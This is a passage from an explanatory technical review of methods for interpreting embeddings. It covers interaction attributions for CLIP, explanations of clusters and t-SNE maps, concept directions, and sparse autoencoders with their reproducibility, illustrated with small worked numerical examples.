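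A mismatch can also lower CLIP's similarity score for a caption. In photographs with two different objects, the score between a word and its own object was positive 97% of the time, while the score between a word and the other object was negative 66% of the time. Replacing one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one lowered the score between the word and the object's region in 95% of cases in a set of 100 COCO captions edited by hand, and in 74% of cases in a larger set of automatically generated captions.

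### Masking instead of differentiating

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP, which needs no derivatives. It hides random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's similarity each time, and fits the approximation

similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible patches and words, and the second over all pairs of them, whether a patch and a word, two patches or two words. In the linear example, the dot product is 1 when a₁ and b₂ are both visible and 0 otherwise, so that pair scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

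The user chooses the probability p that each patch or word stays visible. With p = ½, the fitted pair scores are Banzhaf interactions, which are related to the Shapley value but weight every set of visible features equally. A higher p hides less, so the masked images and captions are more like CLIP's training data. In deletion tests, p = 0.7 worked better while at least half of the input was visible, and p = 0.3 worked better below that.

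FIxLIP saves time because CLIP encodes images and text separately. It can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption to get a million similarities from 2,000 encodings. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens still have 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs FIxLIP first selects the patches and tokens with the highest individual scores, for example the top 72, and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them.

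To compare methods, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into a grid and used the names of the objects as the caption. The test measures how much of the total score correctly links a word to its own photograph or counts against the wrong ones. A random method scores 0.25:

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a gradient heatmap | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
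| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The two single-feature methods fail because they can't link each word to its own object, as in the dog-and-car example. FIxLIP did better than integrated Jacobians on the insertion and deletion tests, possibly because it also scores single features and pairs within one input. But those tests favour FIxLIP because they measure the similarity of partly masked inputs, which is what it fits.

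FIxLIP can reveal matches that a person would call wrong. In one image, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar".

Explanations that score each token separately can be hard to read for medical captions. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and FIxLIP then scores each fragment. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, use a grammar parser to group the fragments into phrases and hide each phrase as a whole. Grouping makes the heatmaps much easier to read, but the gain in faithfulness is less clear. On captions of fewer than ten words, it raised the gap between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, which is small relative to the standard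 deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. On captions of more than 30 words, the ungrouped tokens did slightly better.

### Do the scores resemble where people look?

In 1999 the psychologists Altmann and Kamide showed people a drawing of a boy with a cake and several toys. When people heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before anyone had mentioned it. When they heard "the boy will move", they didn't favour the cake, since the boy could also move the toys.

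In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) looked for the same pattern in four CLIP models, using the 18 original drawings. They computed integrated Jacobians for each sentence and drawing, and summed the scores of the words up to a given point. They then set negative values to zero and scaled the scores so that the whole image summed to 1. Their measure is the target object's score minus the average score of the other objects.

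Before the noun, verbs like "eat" raised this measure by 0.27 more than verbs like "move", and the difference was significant in each of the four models. At the noun, the difference was only 0.03. A comparison using only CLIP's text encoder and the names of the objects found a weak, non-significant trend, so the drawings seem to matter.

Shankar and colleagues compared the scores with the published pattern, not with recordings of people's eye movements. They also acknowledge that CLIP may just associate "eat" with cakes rather than predict anything from the whole sentence. People in the human experiment may have done the same, since only the verb changed.

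A further problem with the timing is that the scores for earlier words could contain some information about the noun that follows. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so its vector for "eat" contains no information about "cake". But the researchers encoded the complete sentence, and the score for "eat" measures how that word affects the representation of all the words together, including "cake". Both versions of a sentence end with the same noun, so this is less likely to explain the whole difference between the verbs. Encoding "the boy will eat" by itself would prevent the noun from affecting the score.

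The choice of models and settings matters too. A fifth model gave negative scores to the target object as soon as the verb appeared, and Shankar and colleagues excluded it as faulty. They also tried several ways of handling negative scores and reported the one that worked best. The parallel is interesting, but 18 drawings and four related models are too few to show that CLIP's scores predict where people look in general.

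### Interactions within one input

Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP score only pairs with one feature from each input. But words also change each other's meaning within a sentence, as "not" does in "not good". Suppose one encoder returns a₁ × a₂, which is 1 only if both features are present, and another returns the average of a₁ and a₂. Let the other input have a single feature b₁ with a representation of 1, and let every feature be 1 with a baseline of 0. Integrated Jacobians give the same scores for both encoders:

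| Pair | Encoder a₁ × a₂ | Encoder (a₁ + a₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ with b₁ | ½ | ½ |
| a₂ with b₁ | ½ | ½ |

Removing a₁ would lower the similarity to 0 in the first case but only to ½ in the second, and the pair scores do not reflect this difference.

FIxLIP with p = ½ distinguishes the two encoders. For the first encoder, it also gives ½ to the pair of a₁ and a₂, but for the second it gives that pair 0. The first encoder's similarity depends on three features at once, which pairs can only approximate, so the fitted value with everything visible is 0.875 instead of 1.

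Meta-attributions measure how much each word changes the score of each patch in an ordinary heatmap of the image. Baniecki and colleagues compute them with Shapley values in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. In the four-photograph test with CLIP, this raised the test score of one attention-based heatmap from 0.25 to 0.90, compared with 0.86 for integrated Jacobians and 0.79 for FIxLIP. The same approach can measure how two words, such as "black" and "dog", jointly affect one patch. But 196 patches and 30 tokens form about 1.9 million possible groups of three, so someone has to decide in advance which ones to examine.

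## Why does an input land in a given cluster or place on a map?

Biologists who measure thousands of genes in thousands of cells often sort the cells into clusters or draw a map on which similar cells lie close together. A cell's cluster or position depends on how it compares with many other cells. Clusters are easier to explain than maps because a simple rule determines which cluster a cell belongs to.

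### Rewriting a clustering as a network

The k-means algorithm gives each cluster a centre and assigns every point to the nearest one. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, showed how to rewrite this rule as a small neural network without any retraining. Let m be the centre of the point's own cluster and mₖ the centre of a rival cluster k. The first layer calculates how much farther the point x is from each rival, in squared distance:

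hₖ = ‖x − mₖ‖² − ‖x − m‖² = 2(m − mₖ)·x + ‖mₖ‖² − ‖m‖²

The squared terms in x cancel, so hₖ is a linear function of the features. The second layer takes the smallest hₖ, because a point belongs to a cluster only if that cluster fits the point better than every other cluster does. This minimum is the evidence for the cluster, and LRP can divide it among the features.

Suppose the centres are (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the point is (1, 5). The squared distances are 26 and 34, so the evidence for the first cluster is 8. The linear formula gives the same result, −8 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 16 = 8. Multiplying each feature by its weight would give scores of −8 and 0 and leave 16 unassigned, as if the first feature counted against the cluster. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore measure each feature from the midpoint between the two centres, here (2, 0):

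score of the first feature = (1 − 2) × (−8) = 8

score of the second feature = (5 − 0) × 0 = 0

The second feature has the larger value, but it contributes nothing because the two centres agree on it.

With only two clusters, these scores are Shapley values with the midpoint as the reference. Comparing squared distances one feature at a time gives the same scores, 9 − 1 = 8 and 25 − 25 = 0, so the network isn't needed here. It becomes useful when there are more than two clusters.

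If a third centre is added at (0, 12), its hₖ is 24 and the evidence is still 8. Crediting all of it to the nearest rival would make the explanation change abruptly whenever another rival became the nearest, so the method divides the evidence among the rivals in proportion to exp(−βhₖ), where β is one over the average evidence in the dataset. If β is 1/8, the rival at (4, 0) receives 7.05 and the one at (0, 12) receives 0.95. The third centre differs from the first only in the second feature, so that feature now scores 0.95.

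### What cluster explanations reveal

K-means separates clusters with straight boundaries, which fit few real groups. Kauffmann and colleagues extend the method to kernel k-means, which represents a cluster by several points instead of one centre. They also extend it to clusters of an encoder's representations, where LRP continues backwards through the encoder to the pixels. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, by Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to classifiers that compare an input with stored examples.

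In one experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues fixed the clusters to match the ten classes of handwritten digits. Plain k-means put 63% of the digits in the right cluster, while the kernel and deep versions got more than 90% right. For a "3", the heatmap highlighted two blank areas at the left edge of the digit. Filling them in would turn the "3" into an "8", so the absence of ink can affect the result as much as its presence. The heatmap can also be split into one part for each competing cluster. For a "0", the part that ruled out "1" was a vertical bar.

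An insertion test recorded when the restored point entered its cluster, and the network method came first in 14 of 16 comparisons. On the five k-means models, it beat the feature-by-feature comparison with the nearest rival by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. However, ranking features by their squared values, which ignores the clusters, came within 0.1 points of the network method on two datasets. This ranking would put the wrong feature first in the example above, so the test is not very demanding on those datasets.

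Explanations can also change how people judge a clustering. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 internet newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, scoring 32% on a scale where random clusters average 0, but some of the mismatches made sense. For example, two messages from different newsgroups shared a cluster because of the word "version" and related words such as "DOS" and "windows". A few chosen messages can show that a cluster has a sensible theme, but not that most of its members share it.

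The method can also summarise what a network represents. Kauffmann and colleagues took the vectors that the image classifier VGG-16 computes at different positions in one picture, sorted them into eight clusters, and drew a heatmap for each cluster. In a painting of dogs playing poker, clusters from a middle layer highlighted edges and textures such as fur. Clusters from the last block of layers covered whole objects, including a lamp and the dogs.

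### Why maps are harder

t-SNE and UMAP are the most common ways to draw a map of complex data. openTSNE's *How t-SNE works* describes the aim as a low-dimensional picture, usually flat, in which points that were close in the original data stay close. UMAP does this by pulling similar points together and pushing others apart, as *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* explains.

Neither method, in its standard form, produces a function that computes a cell's position from its genes, so Integrated Gradients has nothing to differentiate. The position depends on all the other cells, and Zikry and Allen (2025) point out in *LIMEADE* that a new cell can't be added without refitting the map.

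The axes are a second problem because a map, like CLIP's vectors, can be rotated without becoming better or worse. These methods score a map only by the distances between its points. Maps made by multidimensional scaling, an older technique, can also be rotated freely, and *BIOT* (Bibal, Marion and colleagues, 2021) chooses the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

### Explaining a single point

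One approach calculates how a point would move if its features changed slightly. In a finished map, the forces on each point balance. Suppose a point on a line is pulled equally by neighbours at 0 and 1, so it rests at 0.5. If a change in one gene makes the pull towards 1 10% stronger, the point moves to 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. Gradient methods for t-SNE calculate these shifts for every feature. The simplest version holds the other points still, although they would also move if the map were redrawn.

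Other methods, such as LIMEADE, fit a simple model to the map around one point, much as LIME does for a classifier. The results can depend heavily on which neighbours the simple model uses, and understanding a whole region still requires combining many explanations.

### Explaining a neighbourhood

*LAVA* (Stresec and Gonçalves, 2025) explains regions of a map instead of individual points. It covers the map with overlapping neighbourhoods and uses the original data to measure how strongly each pair of features is correlated within each one. With 1,000 genes, there are 499,500 pairs. It then looks for modules, which are patterns of correlation that recur in many neighbourhoods.

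A neighbourhood can contain several modules, each with a strength between 0 and 1. LAVA approximates each correlation by the largest contribution from any module. If one module contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to a pair of genes and another contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, the approximated correlation is 0.6. Adding the contributions would give 1.0, a perfect correlation that neither module implies.

Stresec and Gonçalves studied handwritten digits using neighbourhoods of 3,000 images. One module captured a pattern shared by the digits 3, 5 and 8, and another captured a pattern shared by 4, 7 and 9. They also studied a map of about 225,000 kidney cells, with 500 cells per neighbourhood. One module tended to be stronger in neighbourhoods with more cells from patients with chronic kidney disease (correlation 0.28). Its genes were linked to processes such as the response to DNA damage. The diseased cells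 formed no visible group on the map, so looking at its clusters alone would not have revealed the module's link to the disease.

The correlation is modest, however, and probably less certain than its reported p-value (below 0.01) suggests, because overlapping neighbourhoods share cells and so aren't independent. When Stresec and Gonçalves repeated the analysis, the average pattern across all modules stayed very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.88, but LAVA divided it into modules less consistently. A biologist should check that an interesting module reappears in other runs.

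LAVA may also miss the feature that caused a neighbourhood to form. Suppose every cell in one region has the same high level of a gene that is absent elsewhere. That gene could be why the cells lie together, but its level doesn't vary within the region, so it can't be correlated with anything there, and LAVA sets its correlations to zero. Stresec and Gonçalves note that the method finds related features whether or not the model used them, which helps with discovery but means that a module doesn't show why the algorithm put the cells there.

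### Training an encoder to copy the map

*MEDALLION* supplies the missing function by training an encoder to predict a cell's two coordinates on the finished map from its genes. Integrated Gradients then scores every gene for each coordinate, and a gene's importance is the sum of its two absolute scores. The encoder can also place new cells on the map.

The first experiment used a t-SNE map of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. Nobody knows the true importance of a pixel for a t-SNE map, so the researchers compared the scores with pixel importances from two classifiers that recognise digits, a neural network and a random forest. These are the average correlations for individual images:

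| Method | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| MEDALLION, encoder only | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| MEDALLION, encoder trained with a decoder | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BIR, a local model based on LIME | −0.010 | 0.114 |
| LIMEADE | −0.016 | 0.040 |

MEDALLION did best, but the comparison is indirect. A classifier relies on the pixels that separate digits, while t-SNE is designed to preserve similarities of every kind, including slant and thickness. The neural network's importances also came from Integrated Gradients, which could favour MEDALLION, although MEDALLION also did best on the random forest's importances. The researchers also tested their own implementation of a gradient method for t-SNE, which took 14 hours and returned scores near zero everywhere. The original implementation may perform differently.

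The decoder in the second version helps to find points that the map represents badly. It reconstructs each image from its position on the map. Two handwritten 1s lay near the 2s, and the decoder reconstructed them as 2s. Their heatmaps highlighted pixels typical of a 2.

For single-cell data, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring genes were known markers of each cell type. On a 6,912-gene map of immune cells from melanoma patients, the top ten genes for B cells included the markers CD79B and MS4A1. The top ten for natural killer cells included NKG7 and GNLY, even though these cells had no separate region on the map. On a map of 23,800 cells from the mouse brain, known markers ranked highly for several types of neuron but not for astrocytes, which the decoder also reconstructed poorly.

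Finding these markers is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since any model that predicts a cell's position accurately is likely to rely on genes that identify its type. The paper acknowledges that the encoder may reproduce the original method's coordinates while using the features differently. When many genes rise and fall together, the encoder could rely on one of them while t-SNE's distances depend on them all.

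Glass Box UMAP avoids this gap by drawing the map with a network built so that the features' contributions sum exactly to the coordinates. But this produces a new map, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

### Does turning the map change the scores?

As the small encoder showed, sums of absolute scores depend on the choice of axes. For MEDALLION, this means that turning the map can even change which gene ranks first. Suppose gene A scores 5 on the horizontal coordinate and 0 on the vertical one, while gene B scores 3.2 and 2.4. Now turn the map clockwise by about 37 degrees, and turn the encoder's output with it:

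| Gene | Scores before | Sum of absolute scores | Scores after | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5 | (4, −3) | 7 |
| B | (3.2, 2.4) | 5.6 | (4, 0) | 4 |

Gene B ranks first before the turn and gene A ranks first after it, although the distances between the cells don't change. The score vectors keep the same lengths, 5 for gene A and 4 for gene B.

The effect is limited because, on a flat map, the sum of absolute scores is always between 1 and about 1.41 times the length. Two genes can therefore change places only if their lengths differ by a factor of less than 1.41. A dominant gene will stay on top, but genes near the bottom of a top-ten list could easily drop out.

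### Which dimensions matter most?

An autoencoder for gene expression may have hundreds of dimensions instead of two, so a biologist first needs to know which ones to examine. *PAUSE* (Janizek, Spiro and colleagues, 2023) ranks them by how much each one helps the decoder reconstruct the data. It uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in squared reconstruction error among the dimensions.

Suppose the true expression of two genes is (3, 1), and the decoder outputs its two input dimensions unchanged. The squared error is 3² + 1² = 10 when both dimensions are at a baseline of zero, and it falls to zero when they are 3 and 1. The first dimension accounts for 9 of the reduction and the second for 1.

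This ranking also depends on the axes. If the first axis pointed along (3, 1), that dimension alone would account for all 10. PAUSE largely avoids this problem by using autoencoders with named dimensions, each of which receives information only from the genes in one known biological pathway, such as a chain of reactions in the immune system.

Janizek and colleagues average the signed scores over all cells because, they argue, extra pathway information should never increase the error. But it can. If the true value is 1 and the decoder adds two dimensions with values of 2 and −1, the first reduces the error by 2 and the second increases it by 1. Such effects could cancel in the average and make an active pathway look unimportant.

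They tested PAUSE on three single-cell datasets of 1,288 to 13,576 cells each. In one test, they replaced the highest-ranked pathways with their average values and measured how fast the error grew. In the other, they trained new models using only the highest-ranked pathways and measured how fast the error fell. PAUSE beat all four alternatives on both tests in all three datasets, and in three more. Both tests measure reconstruction error, the same quantity PAUSE divides among the pathways, so they suit PAUSE better than they suit rivals that look for differences between groups.

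One of the datasets contained blood cells, some of them treated with interferon beta, an immune signal. PAUSE ranked interferon signalling among its top ten pathways without using labels for which cells were treated. But in intestinal cells infected with a parasite, it missed a plausible immune pathway that ranked in the top ten when infected cells were compared with healthy ones. PAUSE finds the largest sources of variation, so it can miss the effects of a disease when they are smaller.

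Scoring the genes behind each dimension can reveal differences between dimensions for the same pathway. In a model of immune T cells, two such dimensions had the same top two genes, PTPRC and PTPN22. The genes pushed in opposite directions in the first dimension and in the same direction in the second. Only the second dimension separated stimulated cells from unstimulated ones.

Janizek and colleagues also applied PAUSE to brain samples collected after death in several studies of Alzheimer's disease. The top-ranked dimension concerned energy production in mitochondria, and four of its 20 highest-scored genes code for proteins in a group called Complex I. The researchers then experimented on worms that become paralysed as they accumulate amyloid beta, a protein linked to the disease. Reducing the activity of any of 13 Complex I genes delayed the paralysis. This supports further research on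 Complex I, but it is weaker evidence for the ranking, because the researchers did not run the same experiment on genes from pathways that PAUSE had ranked low.

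## What do the directions in a representation stand for?

Unlike the pathway dimensions in PAUSE, CLIP's 512 coordinates have no names. But a property of an image may correspond to a direction that combines many coordinates, just as north-east on a map combines north and east.

### Learning a direction from examples

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns one direction for each concept. To study stripes, for example, a researcher runs images with and without stripes through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of resulting vectors. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images. If the space rotates, v rotates with it, so the choice of axes doesn't matter.

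TCAV then measures whether a small step along v would raise the score of a class such as "zebra". Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the score's derivatives with respect to the two coordinates are 2 and −1. The score rises at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so stripes count in favour of "zebra" for this image. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive. An encoder has no class score, but TCAV can use another explanation target instead, such as the similarity to a second image.

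Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CEIR*, point out that the user has to define every concept and build a labelled dataset for it. The examples also need careful selection, because if most of the striped images show animals on grass, v may partly stand for grass. TCAV can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Cui and colleagues avoid the labelling by having GPT-4 list concepts and CLIP judge how well each one fits an image, but they use the results to train a new representation.

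### Splitting a vector without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of directions from unlabelled vectors. Its input is a finished representation x, and its hidden layer is usually several times larger than x. The first step computes one activation for each direction:

h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

The second step rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the directions, which are the columns of W_d:

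x̂ = W_d h + b_d

Here the W's are learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or small activations to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ hᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activation, so the network learns to use few directions at a time.

The small encoder from earlier sections returns the vector (1, 2) for the input (1, 1). A dictionary for this vector might have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the first step takes the dot product with each direction, the activations are 1, 2 and 2.2. Keeping only the largest gives a reconstruction of 2.2 × C = (1.32, 1.76). The residual, the part left over, is (−0.32, 0.24). Its squared length is 0.16, about 3% of the original vector's squared length of 5. A and B together would reproduce the vector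 exactly, but that takes two directions instead of one.

The L1 penalty makes activations too small. With λ = 0.4, the best activation for C alone is 2.0 instead of 2.2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small loss of accuracy. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, as in the example.

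The dictionary needs more directions than the vector has coordinates because of superposition. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes this as the hypothesis that networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions, since only a few concepts are active for any one input. But sparsity can't separate all concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two concepts always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone gives no reason to put them in different directions.

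### Topics in scientific abstracts

*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) tried sparse dictionaries on sentence vectors. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues applied top-k autoencoders to embeddings from an OpenAI text encoder. They trained one dictionary on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and another on 153,000 machine learning abstracts.

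With a dictionary of 3,072 directions and 16 active at a time, the reconstruction error was about 23% of the error from always guessing the average vector. With 12,288 directions and 128 active, it fell to 9%. But the smaller dictionaries were easier to label, probably because their directions stood for broader topics. Some directions in larger dictionaries covered only part of a topic that had a single direction in a smaller one, so the number of topics depends partly on the chosen dictionary size.

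GPT-4o labeled each direction after reading the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. A smaller model then used the label to guess which of six other abstracts activated the direction. The median correlation between its confidence and whether an abstract activated the direction was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. The dictionaries contained directions for scientific topics, as well as for humorous writing and critiques of theories.

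O'Neill and colleagues also used the directions to edit searches. They took the vector of a query, removed one active direction, strengthened an unrelated one, and retrieved ten papers before and after the edit. A language model then had to identify the changed topics from five options. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model's accuracy was about 20% higher than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. This is better evidence than the labels alone because it shows that the directions affect search results in the expected way. However, the experiment used only directions whose labels had already performed very well.

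### Words as a dictionary

CLIP offers a dictionary that already has labels, because its text encoder can turn any word into a vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, encode 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. For an image vector z, SpLiCE looks for the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × Σᵢ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

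where the columns of C are the word vectors. The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from images and the average word vector from words. Nothing needs training, unlike in methods that learn the dictionary, and most descriptions use 5 to 20 words.

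The method assumes that CLIP's vectors add up roughly as concepts do. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures on one blank canvas and approximated the combined image's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. The best weights were each nearly one half, and the resulting sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 to the combined image's vector, so the assumption is only approximately true.

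The next test was whether the rebuilt vectors could still classify images. These are the accuracies with 20 to 35 words per image:

| Dataset | Original CLIP vectors | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy on three other datasets, but a list that long has as many entries as the vector itself, so it does little to summarize it. Accuracy also depends on the vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two words from the dictionary can't describe, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly.

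SpLiCE can reveal patterns in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 women were in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They needed to check because a word can also reflect CLIP's own associations. For example, "doll" was among the top concepts for images of kimonos, although every picture showed a real person.

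### Splitting the vector by attention head

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split CLIP's image vector into contributions from the parts of the network that produced it. They study transformer image encoders, in which every layer adds its output to a running total. The attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, which gather information from the image patches. The final vector is therefore a sum of one vector for each head and patch, plus the contributions of the other layers. All these vectors lie in the space that CLIP shares with text, so they can be compared with sentences.

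Most of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers. Replacing the outputs of all the non-attention layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the 64 heads in the last four layers using a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picks the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's list included "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", which suggests it represents shapes. Others seem to specialise in colours, counting or places.

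Describing each head with 60 sentences and replacing everything else with averages kept accuracy at 72.8%. But a head in this model can vary in only 64 independent directions, so almost any 60 different sentences would cover most of its output. Better evidence for the descriptions is that the ChatGPT sentences beat random directions at every list length tested.

Knowing the heads' roles also helped correct errors. In the Waterbirds dataset, some land birds appear in front of water and some water birds in front of land, and CLIP often classifies the bird by its background. Removing the heads that dealt with places raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In the largest model, removing the place heads raised it only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

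Some heads have no clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) suggests this is because there are far fewer heads than concepts, so each head has to encode several. It therefore splits the contributions further, by neuron. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the head decomposition to other vision transformers. Gandelsman and colleagues measure only what each head adds directly to the final vector, so they miss effects that pass through later layers.

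### Describing a collection of texts

Sparse dictionaries can also describe data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run documents through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and apply a sparse autoencoder to the vector at every token. For each direction, they keep its highest activation in the document. This produces a new embedding with 65,536 coordinates, most of which have written labels. The embedding describes what Llama detects in a text but doesn't explain the vectors of ordinary embedding models.

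Jiang and colleagues compare two collections by looking for directions that are active more often in one than in the other. They tested this on films with known genres and chatbot answers with known tones. The top five directions scored 0.75 on the films and 0.80 on the chatbot answers, where 0.5 means related to the true difference and 1 means the same as it. They also found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, by about 20 percentage points. Producing such findings with a language model alone cost two to eight times as much.

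The sparse embeddings did well at finding texts with a particular property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the sparse embedding returned one that kept repeating itself. Users can also group texts by only the directions they select. Jiang and colleagues used the directions related to reasoning to group solutions to arithmetic problems by how they were written instead of by topic. These groups were not especially distinct. A language model that read only the group descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right group, compared with 42% to 98% for the topic groups from an ordinary embedding.

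### Coordinates that answer questions

Another option is to build an embedding whose coordinates have meanings from the start. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) introduced QA-Emb, in which each coordinate holds a language model's answer to one question, such as "Is the text about sports?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two texts are similar if they get the same answers, and anyone can see which answers differ.

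Each question about each document needs its own call to the language model, so encoding a million documents with 1,000 questions would take a billion calls. The model also has to answer correctly. CQG-MBQA needs fewer calls because it trains a smaller model to predict the answers. To find useful questions, it sorts texts into clusters and has a language model write questions whose answers differ between clusters.

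Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Opitz and colleagues think question-based embeddings don't yet fully match ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit all kinds of text. They add that most comparisons have been with weak baselines such as word counts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), which builds on CQG-MBQA, calls its embeddings comparable to those of black-box methods. Some loss of accuracy seems likely, because a yes-or-no answer discards differences of degree. If the threshold for "yes" is 0.5, a text that scores 0.51 on sport gets the same coordinate as one that scores 0.99.

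Question-based embeddings replace an encoder, so they can't explain the vectors of one already in use. Explaining those vectors still requires a dictionary, and learned dictionaries have a reproducibility problem.

### Do two training runs find the same directions?

Training a sparse autoencoder from different random starting weights can produce a different dictionary of directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each direction from one run with its counterpart in another and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their directions for a small language model, and 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared directions had clear meanings, so a single run misses concepts that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a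 dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Image encoders have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched directions for the encoder DINOv2. To fix this, they required every direction to be a weighted average of real data points, and reported much better agreement. But in *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) showed that all of this method's runs had started from the same dictionary, so they agreed before training began. With different random starts on a small language model, the method's dictionaries were about twice as far apart as ordinary ones (0.35 against 0.17). In *Aligned Training* (2026), the same researchers improved agreement by tying each direction's encoding weights to its decoding weights.

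Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of learned dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries on the language model GPT-2. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but one group reappeared in almost none. Deleting these unstable directions did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many as they did of the stable ones. The unstable directions also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments.

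The unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same region of the space but divided it differently. Many sets of axes describe such a region equally well, so the dictionary has the same problem there as CLIP's coordinates. A researcher can still learn that the region matters, but shouldn't rely much on the label of any one direction within it.

The share of stable directions depends heavily on how many can be active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Allowing more active directions makes the reconstruction more accurate, but can make the directions less stable. The paper also reports that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which directions will be stable, so users might not need to train many dictionaries.

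Good test results don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's directions are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights stayed random. When a simple classifier used five directions to detect a concept, the partly random versions did only 3% to 8% worse. A version whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points matched the fully trained autoencoders on some measures of reconstruction.

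Most of these experiments used the internal vectors of language models, so the percentages may differ for text embeddings like those of O'Neill and colleagues. SpLiCE avoids the problem because its dictionary is fixed, but its descriptions still depend on which words someone chose for that dictionary.

### Do the labels fit weaker examples?

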